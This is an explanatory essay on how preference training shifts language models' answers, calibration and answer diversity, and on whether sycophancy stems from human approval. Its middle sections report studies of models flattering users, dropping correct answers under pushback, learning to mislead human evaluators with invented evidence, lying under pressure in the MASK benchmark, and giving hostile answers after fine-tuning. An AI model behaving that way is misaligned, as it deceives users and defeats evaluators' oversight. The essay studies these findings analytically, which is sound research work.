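Preference training changes p, a model's chance of answering correctly, before a conversation begins, and the course of the conversation then affects it further. Training raises p when raters prefer the correct answer and lowers it when they prefer a wrong one, in which case the model may end up giving that wrong answer every time.

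### From ratings to a reward

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes its two stages. First, people compare pairs of texts, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences by giving each text a score, called the reward. Second, the language model learns to write texts with a high reward.

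In the usual version, the gap between the rewards of texts A and B determines how likely a rater is to prefer A:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

A gap of 0.5 means about 62% of raters would choose A. Preferences this weak are probably common, since raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time in two studies cited by Korbak and colleagues.

If reward were all that mattered, the best strategy would be to give all the probability to the single text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

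objective = average reward − β × Σ new probability × log(new probability / original probability)

The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. The probabilities that maximise this objective are

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

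### A weak preference and a strong push

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. Raters slightly prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because it is more agreeable, and its reward is 0.5 higher. With β at 0.5, preference training multiplies the wrong answer's weight by e¹, or 2.72, raising it from 0.4 to 1.09. The correct answer's weight stays at 0.6, so its probability falls to 0.6 / 1.69, or 36%. With β at 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or 148, and the correct answer's probability falls to 1%.

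| Answer that raters prefer | Chance of a correct answer, β = 0.5 | Chance of a correct answer, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | 36% | 1% |
| Correct answer | 80% | 99.6% |

The penalty explains why the model still gives both answers when β is 0.5. Switching entirely to the wrong answer would raise the average reward by 0.30, but the penalty would be 0.46. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the same switch would be only 0.09.

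If preference training favours a wrong answer only weakly, the model will still sometimes be right, but if it favours that answer strongly, the model will make the error so consistently that repeating the question would not reveal it. How strongly training favours an answer depends on the reward gap divided by β, so a preference shared by only 62% of raters can determine 99% of the model's answers.

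Even a strong push from preference training can leave a correct answer unlikely if the original model almost never gives it. An answer that starts at 0.1% reaches only 13% when β is 0.1 and the reward gap in its favor is 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that lowering β towards zero concentrates probability on the highest-reward responses among those the original model could already produce.

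The formula describes an ideal result. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate this objective. Training also changes parameters that the model uses for every question, so a preference learned on one topic can affect answers on another. The reward model is also an approximation, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors.

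### Calibration before and after

Base models tend to be well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proposes an explanation. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict text better by lowering that probability, and training to predict text should make such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

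Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers to the same question repeatedly at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly. If such a model gives the same answer in seven out of ten runs, that answer is right about 70% of the time. This relationship was unreliable in instruction-tuned models and in base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

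Preference training adjusts probabilities to match rewards, so it doesn't put the same pressure on them to match accuracy. GPT-4 is the best-known early example. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training, meaning all training after the base model, with improving results on measures of factuality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

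Newer open models show the same trade-off. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted answers into ten groups by the probability the model gave them, compared that probability with the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. The table shows this average, the calibration error, in percentage points.

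| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 7 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10 | 25 |

After post-training, Gemma 3 4B's calibration error was about the same as its error rate, as one would expect if it gave almost 100% probability to a single option on nearly every question. Such a model's answers would hardly vary between runs, even at temperature 1, and it would be wrong on 42% of the questions.

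Part of the increase came from the chat format rather than the training. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 points with the markers that divide a conversation into turns, and by 13.1 points without them. Models' confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared in a user's message, depending on how confidence was measured.

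These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so they can't show how much of the damage came from preference training. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that both instruction tuning and RLHF can make models overconfident. RLHF in particular may cause overconfidence because, according to research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, reward models often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct.

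Some of the loss may be easy to reverse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The training had therefore acted much like a lower temperature, exaggerating the model's preferences without changing their order. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions in a base model's hidden states that control its stated confidence also work in the instruction-tuned version, so the information may survive tuning without reaching the output.

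A higher temperature can't reverse a preference for a wrong answer, though. In the example where the correct answer's probability fell from 60% to 1%, a temperature of 2.5 would raise it only to 14%.

### Fewer different answers

Preference training also narrows the range of what a model writes. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF produced less varied output than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. However, the RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike those they had trained on.

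Raters' taste for familiar text may be part of the reason. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes research from 2025 that traced the narrowing partly to this taste and named it typicality bias. The formula shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the reward includes α × log(original probability), so that a text scores higher simply for being more probable. The new probability is then proportional to

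original probability^(1 + α/β)

which has exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + α/β). With α equal to β, the temperature is effectively 0.5, and an answer that started at 60% against a single alternative rises to 69%. The favorite answer gains whether it is right or wrong. If α were 1.5 times β, the effective temperature would be 0.4, which is the amount of sharpening that Kadavath and colleagues' setting of 2.5 would exactly undo.

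On factual questions, preference training can narrow a model's answers to one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers but direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. After DPO, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, so semantic entropy can't separate misconceptions from correct answers on those questions. These figures don't show how much of the agreement is due to preference training, because a base model also gives just one answer to questions that are easy for it.

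A model that answers consistently when a question is repeated may still answer differently when the question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which was trained with RLHF, and found that differences between paraphrases made up a larger share of the chat version's total variation. The study concludes that the chat version was more sensitive to wording. However, that share also rises if the answers to each wording become more uniform, even if rewording has no more effect than before. In either case, someone who repeats a question word for word would miss a larger share of the variation with a chat model than with a base model.

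### When a program checks the answer

Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula stays the same, but correct answers now always get a higher reward than wrong ones. If training followed the formula exactly, it could never make a correct answer less likely.

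In practice, training sometimes changes the odds of a correct answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two measures: their accuracy on a single try, and the share of problems they solved at least once in many tries. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems it had not trained on and 500 easier problems from a different set.

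| Training steps | Competition problems, one try | Competition problems, 256 tries | Easier problems, one try | Easier problems, 256 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the competition problems, accuracy on a single try almost tripled, but the trained model could not solve about 40 problems that the base model could. To see how both can happen, suppose the base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.01, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 tries falls from 92% to zero.

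The way the algorithms learn may be part of the reason. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GRPO, a common algorithm, scored each answer against the average of its group. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. That happens 92% of the time when p is 0.01, but 6% of the time when p is 0.3. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves fairly often, and this may make it less likely to try an unusual approach that would solve a harder one.

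Yue and colleagues saw this pattern when they measured accuracy on each problem. After training, more problems were near 100%, but more were also at zero. Less random output explains only part of the loss. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model. Adding the penalty for drifting didn't help, but they set β at only 0.001. By the formula, a reward of 1 would then multiply a probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so this result is little evidence of what a stronger penalty would do.

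The paper concludes that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, without adding new ones. The table supports this less firmly than the paper's wording suggests, because the trained model solved about as many of the easier problems as the base model did when each had 256 tries.

Lucky guesses are another concern. Yue and colleagues ran some of their tests on the AIME, a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and a base model's more varied answers give it more chances. So they read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For five of the six hardest AIME problems they could assess, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

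Later experiments show that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never solved in 128 tries. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) added a little guidance from a teacher model on problems slightly too hard for the model, so that some attempts succeeded and the algorithm could learn from them. This increased the number of problems solved in 256 tries more consistently than ordinary training did. The guidance is outside help, however, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a model could solve more problems after training on a stronger model's solutions.

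*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sets of results by proposing that training moves probability between answers in two stages. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mostly improves a model's choice among solutions it can already find, but may produce new ones near the limit of its ability.

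For someone who asks once, the gain in single-try accuracy matters far more than a solution that turns up once in 256 tries. But the training can also make errors harder to spot. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards worsen calibration and increase hallucination. It proposes an extra reward for correct answers that agree with the model's other attempts and for wrong answers that disagree with them. A model trained this way should vary its wrong answers between attempts, so repeating a question would reveal more of its errors.

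### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also disturb facts that a model has stored, even when every training example is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in PaLM 2-S, a base model Google released in 2023. They asked it each question with ten sets of worked examples, using both greedy decoding and sampling. Its greedy answer was always right for 24% of the questions and sometimes right for another 23%. It got a further 17% right only when sampling, and never got the remaining 36% right.

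They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on questions from one of these groups, and tested them on different questions. The copy trained on facts the model had never got right learned them slowly. When the researchers stopped training early, at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, this copy still answered 95.6% of the always-right questions correctly. After 50 passes through the training data, when it had learned all the new facts, it answered only 55.8% correctly. A copy trained for just as long on always-right facts still scored 98.4%, so the length of training didn't cause the drop.

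The damage also spread to unrelated subjects. For instance, learning unfamiliar facts about where places are could lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give answers without basing them on what it had stored. Research cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) offers a more specific possible explanation, having found that newly learned answers became more probable even where they were irrelevant. Neither explanation shows whether the old facts were gone or only harder to recall. One could test this by briefly retraining the damaged model on other familiar facts and checking whether the lost answers came back.

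The facts that the model got right only some of the time were the most useful for training. A copy trained on them answered 69.9% of the other sometimes-right questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a copy trained on always-right facts, and it did almost as well on the always-right questions. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model's inconsistent answers more reliable without teaching it the facts behind them.

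Replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. When half the training facts were unfamiliar and training stopped early, the ordinary copy answered every question and got 43% right. The copy trained to abstain answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 correct answers instead of 43, but only 22 wrong ones instead of 57.

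These results come from a single older model and questions with short answers, and developers would normally use far fewer than 50 passes. But the remedy takes little work, and according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took the findings into account when it trained Llama 3, choosing examples that matched what the base model had already learned.

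## Do models give false answers because people prefer them?

When preference training favors a false answer, the model may give it even though it could have given the true one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) cites this problem as a reason to look for knowledge inside a model instead of relying on its output. A model that learns to imitate people also learns their misconceptions, and a model that learns to please raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because they thought the training objective caused it, not a lack of ability.

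This misalignment hypothesis claims more than that models flatter people. The model must give the true answer when nobody seems to want another one, it must give a false answer when approval and truth diverge, and training must have caused the difference. In terms of p, training's contribution is

effect of training = drop in p after training − drop in p before training

where the drop is the difference between p for a neutral question and p when the user favors a wrong answer. Suppose a finished chatbot is right 90% of the time when someone asks neutrally and 50% of the time after the user suggests a wrong answer. For the base model, the figures are 80% and 70%. The drops are 40 and 10 points, so training accounts for 30. Most experiments test only finished chatbots and therefore measure only the 40.

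### Looking for an answer the model doesn't give

Burns and colleagues developed a probe that needs no labelled answers. Their method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and the probe uses the hidden states to give each a probability of being true. If these probabilities are a and b, they should add up to 1, because exactly one statement is true. They also shouldn't both be 0.5. The method therefore looks for the probe that minimises

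(a − (1 − b))² + min(a, b)²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 cost 0.25.

On average across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time and the models' outputs were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for the outputs' bias towards one answer. An ordinary probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. In the test closest to the hypothesis, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, but the probe's accuracy on it stayed above 82%.

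UnifiedQA's hidden states evidently still held a usable signal when its output got worse. But the false examples had little effect on most of the other models, and UnifiedQA's errors came from those examples rather than from people's approval of false answers. The probe may also have found something other than truth. A probe that tracked what a particular speaker would say would satisfy the same formula, because that too flips between a statement and its negation.

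### What raters and reward models prefer

The best-known study of the raters themselves is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They first tested five chatbots for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. LLaMA 2 had the largest drop and GPT-4 showed the smallest effects. The chatbots also went along with mistakes they could have corrected. For example, they could name John Donne as the author of his poem "Song", but often discussed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user had attributed it to her.

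Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference data reward this behavior, using 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the human choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

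Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features of the responses people preferred, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. Strong training can magnify a six-point effect. If 56% of raters prefer the agreeable answer and β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1, the reward formula multiplies the odds of that answer by about 11.

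The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and compared responses that endorsed them with responses that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the endorsement if the correction also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less often on harder misconceptions.

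The comparison favored the endorsements because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model, while the bare corrections were short texts written by people. The 95% therefore shows how often the reward model prefers unusually persuasive falsehoods, and it would prefer ordinary ones less often.

Another experiment tests the hypothesis more directly because true answers were available. A model instructed to flatter wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception. A perfect judge could find a truthful response for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, but Claude 2's reward model picked a truthful one for only about 25%. When the researchers put a request for truthfulness before the conversation, the reward model picked truthful responses more often, so it evidently had some information about truthfulness that it didn't normally use.

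Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes increased when Claude 2 was trained on that reward model with reinforcement learning. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model reduced the repetition of mistakes and the bias towards users' answers. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training contributes too.

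### More convincing without being more accurate

Raters can also reward a false answer because they don't notice it is false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this in two models with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

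For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
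| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the outputs, which is worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the tests people were likely to run.

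This is strong evidence that training for approval can increase approval without making answers more accurate, but weaker evidence that the models internally represented the right answers and gave wrong ones anyway. If training had replaced true answers with false ones that people preferred, accuracy should have fallen, but it stayed about the same. A probe that had almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model also did no better than chance here. The probe may have failed to transfer, as probes often do, or the models may have had no internal sign that these arguments were wrong. Larger models and judges with more time could give different results.

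### What happens when the user objects

Sharma and colleagues tested how chatbots responded when a user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The chatbots often switched from a right answer to a wrong one, even when they had rated their confidence as high.

The climate study by University College London and UNESCO, published in November 2026, shows that newer models still have this problem. According to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате*, accuracy did not change when users only introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics, but fell once they started to argue. A model that adapted its answers to what it could infer about the user should have answered sceptics differently from the start.

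News reports differ on how far accuracy fell. IBTimes UK reports a fall of 31 to 35 points, while the Italian newspaper l'Adige, in *Meteo e clima, le IA danno ragione agli utenti anche quando sbagliano*, reports a fall to 31–35%, from 88–96% in the most reliable models. The reports also differ on what the eight-in-ten figure means. IBTimes UK gives it as a share of the switches to a wrong answer, but Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the study as finding that "eight times out of 10, models pivoted" at the first mild objection, which could also mean eight in ten of all answers.

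The second reading doesn't fit either account of accuracy, because if 92% of answers were right at first and 80% of those changed, only about 18% would remain right. On IBTimes UK's reading, the first objection overturned roughly three in ten correct answers if accuracy fell by 33 points, or about half if it fell to 33%. Both estimates assume that few answers changed from wrong to right. Even three in ten is high for statements as well established as the role of carbon dioxide in climate change.

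UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, told Hindustan Times that models are "incentivised to agree with their user". The experiment's results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show how the models would have behaved without the incentive.

Older models showed similar weaknesses over long conversations. *Study: Generative AI Succumbs to Conversational Misinformed Pressure and Argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes tests of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. Repeated false statements influenced GPT-3.5 most and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least, and all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same falsehood within one conversation, which the researchers call reverberation. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't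 interpret reliably.

Marvin Slepian, the senior author, argues that researchers have kept finding the same unfixed faults for three years. These models are too old to support that claim about current ones. The study also found that four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance, so changing an answer during a conversation can improve it.

### After the model has given in

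In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested whether a model that accepts a false answer can still give the true one. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. The user then contradicted the answer, asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to an authority. As soon as the model accepted the false answer, they saved the conversation and continued copies of it in different ways. They also asked the question again in a new conversation. All the models in the table ran at temperature zero.

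| Model | Accepted the false answer | Right when asked again in the same conversation | Right in a new conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 90% | 54% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 8% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 52% | 83% | 91% |

The last two columns are percentages of the conversations in which the model accepted the falsehood. Qwen 3.5 4B usually returned to the right answer as soon as someone asked again, so its acceptance was closer to going along with the user than to a change in what it could recall. Llama 3.2 3B usually did not, but its high figure for new conversations shows that it could still recall the fact.

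The questions in the two columns were worded differently, so Dutta and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical final wording. In 46 conversations, Llama was right 16 times with the full history and 42 times when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. Social pressure can't explain the whole gap, because Llama was right only 23 times when the researchers removed all the pressure but left its original correct answer in place. The final question included an instruction to disregard earlier claims, and Llama may have applied this to its own answer.

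For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in this controlled test, the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. How the user argued also mattered. Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer 27 points more often when the arguments came one after another than when they all came together at the end. It gave in only three times under ordinary disagreement. The high rates in the table therefore apply to small models facing a determined user, and are weak evidence of how often a large model would falsely concede to a typical user.

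### Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs

The MASK benchmark separates false statements that a model makes under pressure from those it makes because it has the facts wrong. It first uses neutral questions to establish what the model treats as true, which it calls the model's belief. It then puts the model in a situation that favors a different answer and checks whether the model's statement contradicts that belief. In this sense, a model that has learned a misconception and repeats it under pressure is honest but inaccurate, while a model that knows the truth and states the misconception is dishonest.

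*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes more than 1,500 examples in six groups. In some, the model must continue a draft that contains falsehoods. In others, hidden instructions give it the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Many leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure.

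This agrees with Burns and colleagues' expectation that scale alone wouldn't solve the problem, but it seems to conflict with the Qwen results, where the 9B model gave in much less often than the 2B one. The results probably differ because the models faced different kinds of pressure. A larger model may be better both at resisting a user's bad argument and at following an instruction to mislead someone.

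MASK is also limited in what it can show about preference training, because a model that writes a false press release on request may be doing what it learned to do with any writing task, and raters may not have preferred the falsehood itself. A contradiction counts as a lie only if the belief is stable. A model with p = 0.6 on a true-or-false question would contradict itself in 48% of pairs of answers without any pressure (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a test of honesty has to rule out ordinary variation first.

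### Do base models give in too?

Text that suggests an answer often goes on to agree with it, and a base model may continue it that way. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore not come from preference training, and early tests did find it in base models. But those tests had weaknesses. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that Perez and colleagues placed an invented biography before a question of opinion and counted how often the model agreed with the person described. The questions had no correct answer for the model to abandon, and Perez and colleagues reported no results without the biography for comparison.

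Testing this hypothesis requires comparing models across training stages, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every later version.

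Training after the base model therefore seems to cause most of this behavior. But some of the later versions had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. If those versions already gave in, preference training can't be the only cause. The example answers used in fine-tuning may come from people with the same tastes as the raters, or from chatbots that had already learned to apologise. In that case, human approval would still be the ultimate cause, but the model would have learned the behavior by imitating those answers.

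### When doubt is good evidence

A chatbot that never changed its answer would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake. People object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so an objection should lower a model's confidence. If c is the chance that the answer was right before the objection, and a and b are the chances that a user objects to a right and a wrong answer, then

P(right, given an objection) = c × a / (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

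Suppose users object to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, an objection lowers that chance to 20%, so the model should reconsider the answer. If the chance is 95%, an objection lowers it only to 76%, so the model should keep the answer.

Some experiments show this kind of sensitivity. Researchers at Google DeepMind and University College London had models answer multiple-choice questions, then gave them advice from another model. According to Tom's Guide's *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure*, contrary advice lowered a model's confidence more when a label described the adviser as accurate. Despite the headline, the experiment tested whether models change their answers, not whether they lie, and it involved no user whose approval a model could win. The Arizona finding about obscure topics is also consistent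 with this sensitivity, since models should be less sure of those facts.

Yao and colleagues' results are harder to defend as good reasoning. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. By the formula, firm answers should survive more often. A model that responded sensibly to evidence would not drop an answer it treats as nearly certain just because one person disagrees. This is true even though firmness may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right, since further training tends to make models overconfident.

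Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, warn that researchers measure sycophancy in several different ways and have trouble separating it from related behaviors. The word traditionally implies insincerity for personal gain, and a changed answer can't prove that motive. A fairer test would count the wrong answers a model corrects after an objection as well as the right ones it abandons. If a model changed 40% of both, it would be just as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. If it changed 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, the objections would be helping it correct its mistakes.

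### Rewarding accuracy instead

Preference training can also make a model more truthful if the preferences favor accurate text. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with automatic scores. One version checked the claims in a text against reference articles. Another turned each claim into a question, sampled the model's answers, and gave the claim a higher score if the answers agreed. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B to prefer the higher-scoring of two texts.

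Compared with Meta's own chat version of the same model, the best results were 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. So learning from preferences doesn't have to make a model less accurate. This supports the misalignment hypothesis more than it undermines it, because under that hypothesis false answers come from the gap between approval and accuracy, and the errors fell when the researchers narrowed that gap. However, the version that scores agreement would also reward a misconception that the model repeats every time.

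### A trained fault that appears only sometimes

A fault caused by training doesn't have to appear every time, so a model that answers well in most runs can still have it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides an example, although it used supervised fine-tuning and not human preferences. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

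On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. When the users in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the harmful answers largely disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as the code itself.

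Training had moved some probability to harmful answers but left most of it on ordinary ones, so the same question could get either. If every question had a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who asked a question five times would see no harmful answers about a third of the time (0.8⁵). A preference for agreeable falsehoods could be just as intermittent, so a few correct answers in a row would not rule it out.

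## Do reasoning, voting and self-checking make answers correct or only consistent?

If a model gives the right answer in only some runs, one remedy is to run it several times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) called this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its steps, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, and counted only the final answers. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, PaLM-540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with voting.

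Wang and colleagues reasoned that a problem can often be solved correctly in several ways that all lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. How well voting works depends on whether that is true.

### What a vote can repair

Take the simplest case, in which only two answers are possible and the model is right with probability p. A majority of five answers is right with probability

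10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Number of answers | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting, like a lower temperature, removes variation but not error, so average accuracy stays at 50% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

PaLM gained 18 points from voting because mathematics problems have more than two possible answers. The right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single wrong one. When the right answer has a probability of 0.3, a large vote will almost always pick it if seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, but almost never if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4.

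Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from a Llama model with one billion parameters. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one, and so won the vote, on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model got right in less than half of its attempts. The right answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, so on about 43% it appeared but lost the vote. Accuracy hardly changed after about 64 samples.

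Voting corrects an answer only when the error was due to chance and the model already gives the right answer most often. If a large vote is still wrong, the model's most common answer is wrong, and lowering the temperature or sampling more won't help. Such errors may be common on factual questions. *SSRL* (2025) found only marginal gains from voting on knowledge tasks and suggests that the same wrong answers keep recurring.

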